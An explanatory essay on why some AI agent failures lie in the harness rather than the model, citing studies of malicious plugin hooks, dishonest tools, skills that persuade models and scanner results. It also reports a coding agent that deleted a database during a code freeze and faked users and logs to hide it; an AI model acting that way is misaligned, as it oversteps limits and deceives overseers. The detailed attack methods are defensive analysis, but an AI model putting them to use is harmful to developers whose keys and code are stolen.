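# Agent failures that aligning the model cannot prevent

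## What the model does and what the surrounding software does

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by giving a language model tools. The model is a trained network that reads text and produces more text, including requests to use a tool, such as to open a file, run a command or search for a phrase. The model cannot carry out these requests itself. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries them out, builds the text that the model reads and keeps the records of the session. Anthropic makes this distinction in the glossary for its coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

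Much of the work on AI safety goes into training the model, for example to refuse harmful requests or to take care with irreversible actions. This training, called model-level alignment, shapes what the model says and does. But some agent failures begin and cause harm entirely within the harness and the programs attached to it, so better model training cannot prevent them.

Suppose a developer installs a plugin for a coding agent, and at first the plugin does only what its description promises. Its publisher later issues an update with a new configuration entry that makes the harness run a command whenever a session starts. When the developer next opens the agent, the harness runs the command, which copies the access keys on the machine to a stranger's server. The developer then asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model reads the file, draws a sensible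 diagram and reports that it has finished. No trace of the command or the theft appears in the text the model reads or writes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, staged thefts of this kind with fake credentials and succeeded on all seven harnesses they tested. The plugin and its update were already on the machine when each test began. They did not measure how often a real developer would end up with both.

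The plugin is an extension, meaning third-party code or configuration that a user adds to a harness. The new entry is a lifecycle hook, a command that the harness runs automatically when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session or a change to a file. The command is privileged code, meaning software that acts with the agent's permissions on the host machine and does not need the model's approval. Hooks also have good uses, such as the worked example in Anthropic's reference page, which stops a destructive delete command before it runs. Both this safeguard and the theft depend on the hook running without the model's approval.

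### One turn of an agent

A turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the model gives its final reply, with any number of tool calls in between. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that starts with the same README request, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a very similar sequence. When either harness runs on the user's own machine, it can by default read, change and delete whatever the user can. In the example, the theft was under way before the turn began, because the session-start event comes before the first message.

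The harness first assembles the context, which is the text that the model receives at one step. Codex surrounds the developer's one-sentence prompt with definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may touch), further instructions from several files, and a note of the current folder. Code and configuration determine nearly all of this, and the harness reads the files with the user's permissions. OpenAI's server adds a system message and fixes the order of the first few items. The model plays no part in the selection, and the text it receives has no visible gap where the harness left out a document.

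The harness then sends the context to the serving software, which runs the model, usually on a provider's computers. This software converts the text into tokens (whole numbers that index the model's vocabulary), samples new tokens from the model one at a time and converts them back into text. The server's operator chooses the model and its settings, and the software runs on the operator's machines with the operator's permissions. The operator may not be OpenAI, because a user can point Codex at any server with the same interface. The model gets no information about what happens to its output on the way back to the harness.

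The model now makes its first decision. Based only on the context, it outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, it requests a shell command that prints the README file. At this point the request is only text, so it doesn't use anyone's permissions, and the developer's machine would stay unchanged if the harness did nothing further.

The harness decides whether to carry out the request. In Claude Code, any hook set for this point runs first, and Anthropic's reference page says it can refuse the call or rewrite it. The harness then checks the permission rules that deny, then those that ask the user, then those that allow, and applies the first match. In some modes a person approves the remaining cases, and in others a second model does. If the call is allowed, the command runs with the user's permissions, minus any that a sandbox removes. The sandbox in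 Codex covers only Codex's own shell tool, as Bolin notes, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. The model is idle during these steps. It receives each tool's name and written description, but not the code behind it.

The harness appends the command's output to the context and sends the whole text to the server again. The model learns about the effect of its action only from that added text. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one turn. Since a model can read only so much text at once, the harness eventually performs context compaction, replacing older parts of the context with a short summary that the model works from afterwards. The harness controls when this happens. Codex, for example, does it automatically once the conversation passes a set number of tokens. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, instructions the user gave only in conversation may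 not survive compaction.

The model retains nothing between calls. Codex resends the conversation with every request, and what looks to the user like memory is a record the harness keeps. Claude Code saves this record as a transcript file in the user's home folder, with the user's file permissions, and reads it back when the user resumes the session. The model then receives the file's contents as its past and has no other memory to check them against.

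The last part of the harness is the scheduler, which determines when an agent or a stored task runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's scheduler checks every second for due tasks and starts a stored prompt once the current turn is over. The check doesn't require a running model. Scheduled tasks in the desktop app run on the user's machine with direct access to the user's files, and Anthropic also offers cloud tasks that run while the computer is off.

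Scheduling is less clearly divided between the model and the software than the other steps are. The user usually sets the timetable, but if the user names no interval for a repeating task, the model picks each delay, between one minute and one hour, and can end the repetition when the work is complete. If a run finishes and the model has neither set a new delay nor stopped the loop, the harness schedules one more run about 20 minutes later.

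### What alignment training changes

A model assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible output *y* given a context *x*. Alignment training adjusts the network's weights so that, for a given *x*, good outputs become more likely and bad ones less likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, rewards the kinds of outputs that human raters preferred. Training does not change how the harness produces *x* or how it turns *y* into action. It also does not change anything the harness runs without using *y*, such as the hook in the README example.

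The model can have some influence on hooks. Li and colleagues distinguish producing an event from handling it. A hook that waits for a file edit fires only if something edits a file, so the model can affect whether that happens, but after the edit the harness starts the command on its own. A careful model might also notice the plugin's configuration while working and warn the developer. Deciding whether such possibilities make a failure preventable by the model requires an exact test. If the command ran before the model received any input, a warning would come too late to save the keys.

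### Safety as a property of whole systems

The idea that good parts do not guarantee a safe whole is much older than language models. In the 1950s, aerospace engineers working on American intercontinental missiles developed an approach called system safety, which meant identifying the hazards of the whole system and then eliminating or controlling them. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has spent her career on the safety of software-controlled systems, told MIT News that she came to the subject in the early 1980s, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft wanted help with a torpedo that had 15 microprocessors. When Leveson said it sounded like a reliability problem, the engineer replied that it was a safety problem and that nobody else would help.

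*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while safety is the absence of accidents, and a system can have either without the other. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed as a result, even though its legs and software had both worked. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and concludes that safety "is a system property, not a component property".

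The plugin theft happened in much the same way. The update mechanism delivered an update, the harness ran a registered hook and the model drew its diagram, all as designed. But unlike the lander crash, the theft was deliberate, because someone wrote the hook in order to steal. A designer who removes only the interactions that are likely to occur by chance therefore still has to deal with an opponent who searches for the unlikely ones.

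In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harm comes from the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model writing the email has no access to. Developers could make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming mail.

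They apply the claim mainly to misuse, expect it to hold less strongly for accidents and hostile inputs, and do not call alignment useless. A reply that May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, was closer to their position than the titles suggest. It objected to blanket statements in either direction and held that some interventions belong at the model level.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe the split as one between two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineers assess whether a self-driving car is safe for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety researchers working on the most advanced AI models typically study what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

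In the phishing example, a person carries the text from the model to the victim, and the context the model lacks is largely that person's intention. In an agent, software acts on the model's text. Engineers can inspect and repair that software, but there is also far more of it to get wrong. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a model without memory takes one input and gives one output, so filters at both ends cover it. This overstates what filters can do, since the phishing email would pass them. But agents are still harder to protect, because they keep state across sessions and have powerful tools, so an attacker can plant malicious content weeks before it takes effect.

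In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) go furthest, arguing that the harness should enforce safety by blocking dangerous actions and requiring evidence before it accepts a task as complete. They overstate part of their case when they write that the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in every incident they describe. In one of those incidents, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. A permission gate could have stopped the deletion, but a model with better judgement would not have attempted it. In the plugin theft, the model requested no such action, so better judgement could not have prevented the theft.

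## When a failure is beyond the model's reach

Testing the claim that no model could have prevented the plugin theft requires a description that fits every model anyone might train, regardless of how it works inside. Reinforcement learning provides one called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each action after any history of observations. A language model's observations are the contexts it has received, its actions are its outputs, and its policy is the function π(*y* | *x*) from the previous section. Alignment training can only replace one policy with another.

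If everything except the model's policy is held fixed, including the harness, the extensions, the outside services and the user's habits, each policy leads to the harm with some probability. If that probability is the same for every policy, the failure is beyond the model's reach and no training will change it. Often the probability varies between policies but never drops below some floor above zero, so training can reduce it only to that floor.

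An agent's software can leave the model wholly or partly unable to prevent a failure in three ways. The harm may need only a trigger, code outside the model may change the action the model chose, or the model may see the same text in a safe situation as in an unsafe one.

### Harm that needs only a trigger

Suppose that an event *E* sets off a harmful command, that the harness runs the command without consulting the model, and that the harm cannot occur without *E*. Then

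P(harm) = P(*E*) × P(harm given *E*).

The second factor depends on the command, the harness and the host machine. It is the same for every policy, so the model can change the total only by changing P(*E*).

A malicious hook might do damage in 95% of the sessions in which it fires. If it fires on shell commands, a model that uses the shell in 90% of sessions has a 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 probability of harm per session, and a model that uses it in 60% has a probability of 0.57. The second model is safer only because it uses the shell in fewer sessions, and it may be unaware of the hook. If the hook instead fires at the start of every session, P(*E*) is 1 and the probability of harm is 0.95 for any model, whether perfectly aligned or malicious.

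The 0.95 is an invented figure, but it is close to what Li and colleagues measured. In their 1,000 test runs, the malicious hook fired in about 82% and had its full intended effect in 77% of all runs, which puts the second factor near 0.94. They also ran each harness with several models. In three of the seven harnesses, the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points or less across models, and in one of them, Codex, it did not vary at all. In the other four, the standard deviation was between 4.5 and 9.6 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to hooks on events that depend on tool use. In OpenHarness, for example, the attack succeeded in 62.5% of runs with GitHub Copilot and 85% with Kimi-K2.6.

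The formula predicts this pattern, but the pattern is fairly weak evidence for it. Each pairing of model and harness had only 40 runs, so chance could explain much of the larger spreads, and the tests did not include a model trained to avoid setting off hooks. The argument about the session-start hook does not depend on these statistics, because it is based on the order of events in the code.

### Actions that outside code changes

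Sometimes the model does make a relevant choice, *a*, but the software carries out *g*(*a*), where *g* is code outside the model. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formally models this situation with two probability distributions, one for the actions the policy selects and another for the actions that reach the environment. The two could differ because a human overseer interrupts a robot, a motor is damaged, or compressing a network to fit smaller hardware introduces errors.

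Write *h*(*b*) for the probability that carrying out action *b* causes harm. In a given context *x*,

P(harm) = Σ π(*a* | *x*) × *h*(*g*(*a*)), summing over all actions *a*.

The best any policy can do is pick the action with the lowest *h*(*g*(*a*)). If *g* turns every output into the same harmful command, all these values are equal and the failure is beyond the model's reach. More often, *g* spoils only some actions. For example, a faulty harness might look for folders in the wrong place, so that a request to empty a temporary folder empties the user's documents. A model that knew about the fault could give the full path or leave the folder alone, but one that knows only the tool's written description has no reason to do either.

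Training can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. Langlois and Everitt show that whether a learner adapts to a modification present during training depends on its algorithm. Methods that search directly for the policy with the most reward, such as evolution strategies, aim for the best policy in the modified setting. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, settles on the policy that would be best if nothing altered its actions, so it does not learn to avoid damaging itself. Neither method helps with a fault that first appears after training. The model then has to work out *g* during the session, which it can do only if the faulty harness gives it different inputs from a sound one.

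### Situations that look the same

Any policy depends only on what the model observes, so it behaves the same way in two situations that produce the same observations. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls two hidden outcomes of a request to an outside service observation-equivalent if the service's response is equally likely under both, and if everything the agent looks up before the effect becomes visible also comes back the same. A timeout fits this definition because it looks the same whether the service never acted on the request, acted but its reply was lost, or is still working on it.

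The condition about looking things up matters because a model that can immediately check whether its first attempt worked can tell the situations apart. The outcome then depends on how careful the model is. In such cases, the strongest models in Li's tests, instructed to act exactly once, repeated an action whose confirmation had gone missing only 0.5% of the time, compared with 18% for weaker models. No amount of care is enough when checking cannot settle in time whether the first attempt worked, which Li proves is the case for requests that may arrive arbitrarily late.

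Suppose an action is necessary in a safe situation and harmful in an unsafe one, and the model cannot tell the two situations apart. It then takes the action with the same probability *q* in both. It causes harm with probability *q* when the situation is unsafe, and leaves necessary work undone with probability 1 − *q* when it is safe. These two error rates add up to 1 for every policy, so training can lower one only by raising the other. If one situation in 100 is unsafe, a model that always acts causes harm in 1% of cases. Always acting is still the right choice unless the harm is more than 99 times as bad as the undone work.

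### Blocking events and seeing them

Control engineers have an exact theory of what a controller can enforce when it cannot block, or cannot see, some events. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham introduced it in the 1980s, and its applications include factories, traffic and communication networks. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes a system by *L*, the set of all sequences of events that can physically occur in it. A supervisor follows the events and decides after each one which events may come next, but it can disable only the controllable ones. Machine breakdowns and lost data packets are typical uncontrollable events.

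Let *K* be a non-empty set of acceptable sequences that contains every beginning of each of its members, and let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. *K* is controllable if

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*.

*K*, the set of acceptable sequences, is controllable if every acceptable sequence stays acceptable after any uncontrollable event that could occur next. Ramadge and Wonham state that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable. If it isn't, the designer has to settle for a controllable part of *K*. There is always a single largest such part, though it may be empty. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduces the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding this part.

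The survey illustrates this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor must keep them apart and can close every door except one of the cat's. It succeeds by acting early, shutting the mouse in as soon as the cat leaves its starting room, or shutting the cat in if the mouse moves first.

With a session-start hook, the model has no such early move. The acceptable sequences are those without a theft. The model cannot control the start of the session, the command or the theft, and these can follow one another with no action by the model in between. Any controllable set that contains the moment before the session must therefore also contain the theft, so the largest controllable part of the acceptable set is empty. If the hook instead fires on shell commands, the model controls whether to request the shell, and the safe part that remains consists of the sessions in which it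 never uses the shell.

Observability is the corresponding condition on what the supervisor can see. Some events send it no signal, and some send the same signal as others. *K* is observable if, whenever two acceptable sequences look alike to the supervisor, any event that could follow both is acceptable after both or after neither. A supervisor that works only from the signals can enforce *K* exactly when *K* is both controllable and observable. In one example from Ramadge and Wonham, two vehicles share a one-way track of four sections, and the supervisor gets no signal when a vehicle passes from the first section to the second. The rule they compute keeps the vehicles apart by holding the second at the station until the first has entered the last section, which leaves most of the track empty.

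### How far the analogy holds

The theory's impossibility results carry over best to models. If no supervisor with the model's powers and information could keep the system safe, the model cannot either, because it is at most one of those possible supervisors. The possibility results carry over less well because they show only that some policy would work, and training may not find it. Engineers can compute a supervisor from a specification, but nobody can do this for a language model.

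The phrase "the same powers" needs qualifying, because a model can start actions as well as hold back from them. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes a supervisor as a "disabling agent" and contrasts it with the usual controller, which is a "forcing agent". A model is closer to the controller. It could, for example, request the removal of a suspicious plugin before the plugin's hook fires. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) extends the theory to supervisors that force events. A forced event pre-empts everything else that could have happened next, including uncontrollable events. But the supervisor must still make the same forcing decision after all histories that look alike to it, and Tong and Cai prove that this requirement is strictly harder to meet than the one for a supervisor that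 sees everything.

Forcing therefore lets a model prevent more failures, though not as many as in theory. In the theory, the supervisor gets to make a decision after every event it observes. But a harness calls the model only at certain points, and other programs on the machine can keep running after the model requests a tool. In the session-start theft, the model has no chance to force anything.

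Engineers can also move the line between controllable and uncontrollable events by redesigning the system. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply supervisory control to agents with the roles reversed, so that the harness is the supervisor and the model only proposes actions. Their example is an agent that releases software. Once a rollout starts, the deployment system completes it unaided, and an incident may freeze all releases before the rollout finishes. If completion makes the release public at once, a safe supervisor can never allow a rollout to start, and a better model would not change that. Gu and Zhu solve the problem by splitting the rollout in two. The deployment system first prepares the release, and a separate step, which the supervisor can refuse, makes it public.

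### Refusal, inspection and authorship

A model can always refuse to work, but refusal doesn't prevent every harm. In supervisory control, refusing means disabling every controllable event, which Wonham and colleagues treat as a trivial solution. Gu and Zhu rule it out by requiring that some permitted sequence of steps can always finish the run. Refusal prevents the harm from a shell-command hook but not from a session-start hook, which has already run. If outside code changes the model's output, refusal helps only if the code doesn't change the refusal. When a safe and an unsafe situation look the same to the model, refusal sets *q* to 0, which prevents the harm but leaves all the necessary work undone. Li writes that when a request is still in flight to a service that doesn't protect against repeats, the model "can at best decline to act".

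A fair test compares models that complete their tasks. Suppose that 60% of sessions involve a task that is impossible without the shell. Any model that completes all its tasks then has P(*E*) of at least 0.6, so its probability of harm is at least 0.57. A model that turns down half of the tasks that need the shell can lower that probability to 0.285. This failure is therefore within the model's reach, but only if it refuses work the user wanted.

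A better objection is that a model could read a plugin's configuration before the trigger and advise against installing it. This would work if the plugin were recognisably malicious from the start, but the one in the README example was not, because its hook arrived in an update. When Li and colleagues delivered such an update to Claude Code, the harness loaded three new hooks without telling the user or asking for approval, and no model had a decision to make at that point.

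A harness could hold every update until a model had reviewed it. If the review caught a fraction *d* of malicious updates, a session-start hook in an update would cause harm with probability (1 − *d*) × 0.95. None of these studies measured *d* for a language model. Li and colleagues tested three conventional scanners, an antivirus program and two sets of fixed rules, which together caught 21 of 40 malicious plugins. At that detection rate, the probability of harm would still be 0.45. A capable model might well do better, although attackers would write their plugins to get past it.

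The harness could instead prevent a new hook from inheriting the user's approval of the original plugin. This rule cuts the success rate in Li and colleagues' tests from 92% to zero. That result is guaranteed because the hook never loads, but the rule also doesn't rely on any model's judgement.

The hardest objection to answer is that the model may have written the harness. Ramadge and Wonham conceded that a sharp line between a controller and what it controls might seem artificial, mainly in computer systems. A coding agent can write a harness, and some agents can edit the configuration of the harness they run in. A better model might have written a harness that asks for confirmation before it loads new hooks, in which case the model's policy would have affected the harm.

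Any claim that a model can never prevent a failure has to specify whether it means the model when it writes the harness or when it later runs inside it. The model makes different decisions at each stage, at different times and from different information, and the two stages may involve different models. Improving the model that runs inside the harness does not repair code that another model wrote last year. An agent that tightens its own configuration today may protect tomorrow's session, but not one whose start-up hook has already run. A developer who relies on the good intentions of the model that wrote the harness also has to verify them, and the methods for doing so have limits.

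### Run time and earlier stages

A failure is out of reach only at run time if the running model cannot change its probability but a model used at an earlier stage could have. It is out of reach at every stage if no model makes a decision that could interrupt the events leading to the harm. The table applies these definitions to four cases and assumes that the agent has to complete its tasks.

| Failure | The model at run time | A model at an earlier stage |
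|---|---|---|
| An update adds a malicious session-start hook | Cannot change the probability of harm | Could stop it, if it reviews updates or writes the harness's approval rules |
| An update adds a malicious hook on shell commands | Can lower the probability by using the shell less, down to a floor | Could stop it in the same ways |
| A fault in the harness redirects the model's commands | Can avoid it only if it can detect the fault and a safe command remains | Could prevent it, if it writes or tests that code |
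| A service leaves the agent unable to tell whether a request is still in flight, and does not block repeats | Can only trade duplicates against undone work | Cannot prevent it, unless it helps to design the service |

The right-hand column depends on who built and approved each component, so the same failure can be classified either way. The session-start theft is out of reach at every stage if people wrote the harness and it installs updates automatically with no review by a model, but it is out of reach only at run time if a model wrote the update mechanism. The more of this software models write and review, the fewer failures will be out of reach at every stage. That gives developers a reason to take more care in training the models that write and review the software, but in either case, training the model inside the agent further would leave the probability of the session-start theft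 at 0.95.

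## Extensions and hooks that run without the model's decision

In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the configuration for a lifecycle hook specifies an event, an optional filter that narrows it (to edits of certain files, for example), and a handler, which is usually a shell command. Some events happen once per session, some once per turn and some at every tool call. When a matching event happens, the harness runs the command as a separate process and passes it a short record of the event, such as the name of a tool and the input the model supplied. The process may return a decision or some text, which the harness then acts on. The model receives information about any of this only if the harness adds something to the context.

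Whoever writes a Claude Code hook chooses its handler type. Two of the five types use a language model to evaluate the event, but an attacker can choose a shell command instead. Claude Code also runs all the hooks for an event in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the reference page for the same feature in Codex, one hook there cannot prevent another from starting. A hook that blocks destructive commands therefore gives no protection against a malicious hook on the same event.

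A malicious extension can cause harm through a hook, a tool or a piece of text. The harness runs hooks without the model deciding to. The model does decide to call a tool, but it sees only the tool's description, and a malicious tool's code does more than is described. Harmful text can come in a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that the harness loads into the context. Of the three, only the text has to get past the model's judgement, because it works by persuading the model to do the damage.

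### Tests of malicious hooks

Most of the evidence on hooks comes from a September 2026 study by Li and colleagues. They wrote 40 attack cases with ten aims, including stealing access keys, altering source code, hijacking computing power, loosening the harness's own permissions and falsifying tool results. They ran every case on 25 pairings of a harness with a backend (the model or model service that generates the text), drawn from seven harnesses and five backends, for 1,000 runs in all. An attack counted as successful only if checks outside the agent confirmed every expected effect. Attacks succeeded in 770 runs, had part of the intended effect in 34 and failed in 196, but no harness explicitly blocked one.

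| Harness | Backends tested | Successful runs | Standard deviation across backends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| Codex | 4 | 65.0% | 0 points |
| OpenHarness | 3 | 71.7% | 9.6 points |
| OpenClaw | 4 | 81.9% | 1.1 points |
| OpenCode | 4 | 90.6% | 4.5 points |
| WorkBuddy | 3 | 90.8% | 9.4 points |
| Hermes | 3 | 92.5% | 7.1 points |

The harness affected the attack's success rate more than the backend did. Rates differ by 40 percentage points between Claude Code and Hermes, while the widest gap between two backends on the same harness is 22.5 points, in OpenHarness. If Li and colleagues are right that the spread comes from hooks that run only when the model calls a tool, the models with lower rates used tools less, and their rates are not evidence that they recognised the attack.

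The 77.0% rate applies to cases where the plugin and its hostile update are already in place. The runs used temporary environments with synthetic files, and the rates could differ under company security policies, on other operating systems or with later versions of the harnesses.

Li and colleagues also compared hooks that act directly with hooks that need the model's help, testing both on the same 50 targets on Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the hook itself produced the harmful effect, the attack succeeded on 46 targets (92%). When the hook only placed a malicious instruction in the context and the model had to call a tool to produce the effect, the attack succeeded on 28 targets (56%).

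They attribute the gap to the model's part in the attack, which is only partly right. In 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started, so the model had nothing to refuse. In the 38 runs where the hook started, the attack succeeded 28 times, or 74%. So at most ten failures can reflect the model's judgement, and results from a single model are weak evidence of what a more careful one would do. The direct rate of 92% is also far above the 52.5% for Claude Code in the main tests, which used different cases and backends, so neither number is a general rate for that harness.

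### Hooks that falsify results

Some hooks harm the user by misleading the model. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a user asks for a security check of some source code, and the model calls an inspection tool. The tool correctly reports that the code contains passwords and would let an outsider run commands. A hook that runs after the tool then replaces this report with one that shows a pass and no vulnerabilities. The model reads the false report and tells the user that the code is safe.

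The model cannot tell this situation from one in which the code is sound and the report is honest, because both produce the same text. It could still read the source itself and notice the passwords, but only if the hook leaves the file's contents alone. According to *Hooks*, a guide to Claude Code from Scripps AI Enablement, Claude Code's hooks have been able to replace the output of any tool since May 2026; before that, they could do this only for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for outside tools. Such a hook could also falsify the file's contents as the model sees them, much as a relay between the harness and the model could alter the messages it carries.

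Across the seven harnesses, attacks of this type succeeded in 71.4% of runs on average. The rate was 33.3% on Claude Code and 100% on OpenClaw, but each harness had only 9 or 12 such runs, too few to rank them reliably.

### Hooks and settings inside a project

A project that a developer downloads can also contain a hook, even without a plugin. Claude Code reads some of its settings, including hooks, from a file stored with the project so that a team can share the same configuration. Anyone who can change the project's files can therefore add a hook that runs on every team member's machine.

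*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how two researchers at the security company Check Point tried this with a harmless hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the project. When they agreed, the calculator opened immediately, with no separate question about the hook. They had expected one because Claude Code asked for approval before running a shell command that the model requested. They reported the problem to Anthropic in July 2025, and by late August Anthropic had introduced a clearer warning, but hooks could still run once the user accepted it.

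Donenfeld and Vanunu then found two related flaws in the harness's own code. One let a project start an outside program before the user answered the trust question, so the calculator opened on top of the dialogue box. The other sent the developer's API key, which identifies a paying account, to a server named in the project's settings, also before the user answered. An attacker with that key could read and delete files that the developer's whole team had stored with Anthropic. Anthropic fixed these two flaws in September and December 2025 by making the harness wait for the user's answer. Check Point published all three flaws in February 2026.

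The user's answer also applies to settings other than hooks. In August 2026 Datadog Security Labs showed that other project settings in Codex and Claude Code could still run code from a trusted project before the developer typed a first prompt. Neither route needed the model to respond or the developer to approve a shell command. Vaughan (2026), in *Before the First Prompt*, likens opening a downloaded project in a coding agent to downloading a script from the internet and running it immediately.

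### Tools that do more than they promise

A model does choose to call a dishonest tool, but without information about the tool's hidden behaviour. For example, it may request a currency conversion from a tool that converts the currency but also copies the user's files. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a test set of such tools in *MalTool*. It contains 1,300 standalone malicious tools covering 13 behaviours, such as stealing credentials, deleting the agent's memory and encrypting files, and 5,727 real tools from public directories with the same kinds of malicious code added. When they ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, every one did both its advertised job and the harm. A model that called one would get the result it requested and no sign of a problem.

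The model's request is a trigger in the sense of the earlier formula, and the model can lower the risk only by using the tool less. Hu and colleagues suggest training models to avoid tools with deceptive names or descriptions. That would help when the description reveals the problem. But the altered tools kept the interface and function of the originals, so a model choosing by description could not tell them apart.

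Safety training also failed to stop other models from writing the malicious code. Hu and colleagues tried seven coding models with their safety training intact, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and every one produced working tools for all 13 behaviours. Each tool from the commercial models cost between one and four cents. Newer models may refuse more often, but an attacker can use an open model whose safety training has been removed. Hu and colleagues used three such models in their main tests.

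### Skills that persuade the model

In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested skills that contain no harmful code, only text that leads the model to write and run some. They used three harnesses, three models and 600 tasks. The average success rate ranged from 36% to 62% for leaking confidential data and from 31% to 64% for running an attacker's commands, depending on the configuration. The two scanners they tried flagged none of the original skills.

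In these attacks the harm depends on the model's own decisions, so better training can reduce it. Datadog Security Labs, which found a malicious skill called Clawsights in public circulation, likewise says that training helps models recognise and block malicious intent, but that no model will resist every attempt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, however, the models trained most heavily to follow instructions were easier to deceive. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, a developer who trains a model to be more obedient may also make it easier to misuse.

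### How common malicious extensions are

In early 2026, ClawHub, the public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, did not require any review of submitted skills. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security first audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The total later rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened beyond the original 2,857 skills. *ASTELD* also cites a February 2026 study of agent skills by Snyk, another security company, which reported 1,467 malicious payloads and found prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a model's instructions, in 36% of the skills.

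Hu and colleagues' evidence points to a much lower rate. They cite a separate study that found malicious tools to be rare, and two of them read 200 real tools that scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% among flagged tools. The estimates differ partly because ClawHub was the target of a coordinated campaign, while Hu and colleagues drew on other directories and looked for explicit malice in the code. None of these counts of published skills or tools shows how many people installed them or how many plugins carry a malicious hook.

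### Scanners and reviewing models

A marketplace or a harness could scan extensions before anyone runs them. Li and colleagues tried three scanners, which together missed 47.5% of the 40 malicious plugins. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program, found none. Semgrep, a code scanner, found 19 using five general rules they gave it, and a set of eight rules they wrote specifically for hooks found 20. All three together found only one more plugin than the best scanner alone, which suggests that the two sets of rules detect much the same signs.

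None of the three flagged any of 40 harmless plugins, but Li and colleagues had written these simple plugins for the test. False alarms are a much bigger problem with real software. Hu and colleagues ran six scanners over their malicious tools and over 1,147 ordinary code repositories. About 92% of the malicious tools were flagged by at least one scanner, but so were about two thirds of the ordinary repositories. At these rates, if one repository in 100 were malicious, only about one alarm in 70 would be correct, and a marketplace that removed every flagged tool would lose most of its harmless ones.

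Three of the six scanners use a language model to read the tool's code. Each caught about 37% of the altered tools and between 15% and 41% of the standalone ones. Cisco's scanner raised very few false alarms and caught more than 90% of the standalone tools that sent data to an outside server, but none of those that tampered with a database or tied up the processor.

A second model can also review an agent's actions while the agent works. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) had such a model, called a judge, compare each tool call with the user's task before the harness ran it. The judges that reasonably balanced missed attacks against false alarms blocked 75% to 94% of the malicious plugin calls, in tests where the attacker did not adapt to the judge. If only 1% of calls were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge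 would be malicious. The judge also checks only tool calls, so it does not assess commands that hooks start.

A model could review each update before the harness loads it. It would have both the code and the description, and Hu and colleagues suggest looking for mismatches between the two. But a reviewing model can also be compromised by what it reads, as the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* documents for both Claude Code and Codex.

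### Approval of each hook

Codex asks the user to approve each hook separately. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) dates this check to the releases that followed the general launch of hooks on 14 May 2026. When a user approves a hook, Codex stores a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the definition does. If an update adds or changes a hook, Codex finds no matching approval and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI adds that installing a plugin does not approve its hooks. GitHub Copilot's check is broader, because hooks stored with a project depend on whether the whole workspace has been admitted.

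Separate approval stops a new hook from inheriting the trust given to the old plugin. Removing that inherited trust cut the success rate to zero in Li and colleagues' test, but nobody in the test could approve the new hook, as a user could with a real approval step. If users approve a fraction *a* of the malicious hooks they are shown, the session-start theft succeeds with probability *a* × 0.95. Li and colleagues did not measure *a*, which may be high among developers who see many approval requests.

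For a related reason, their Codex results do not show whether its hook approval check works. Codex now skips unapproved hooks. They report success in 65% of runs, but do not state which version they tested or how its hooks were approved.

Datadog Security Labs found that Codex's hook review covers a hook's definition but not the contents of any file the hook calls, so the old approval still applies if that file changes. Li and colleagues recommend a signature that covers both the plugin's code and its configuration, which would close this gap. OpenAI also offers an option to skip the review in automated runs, intended for operators who have vetted their hooks another way.

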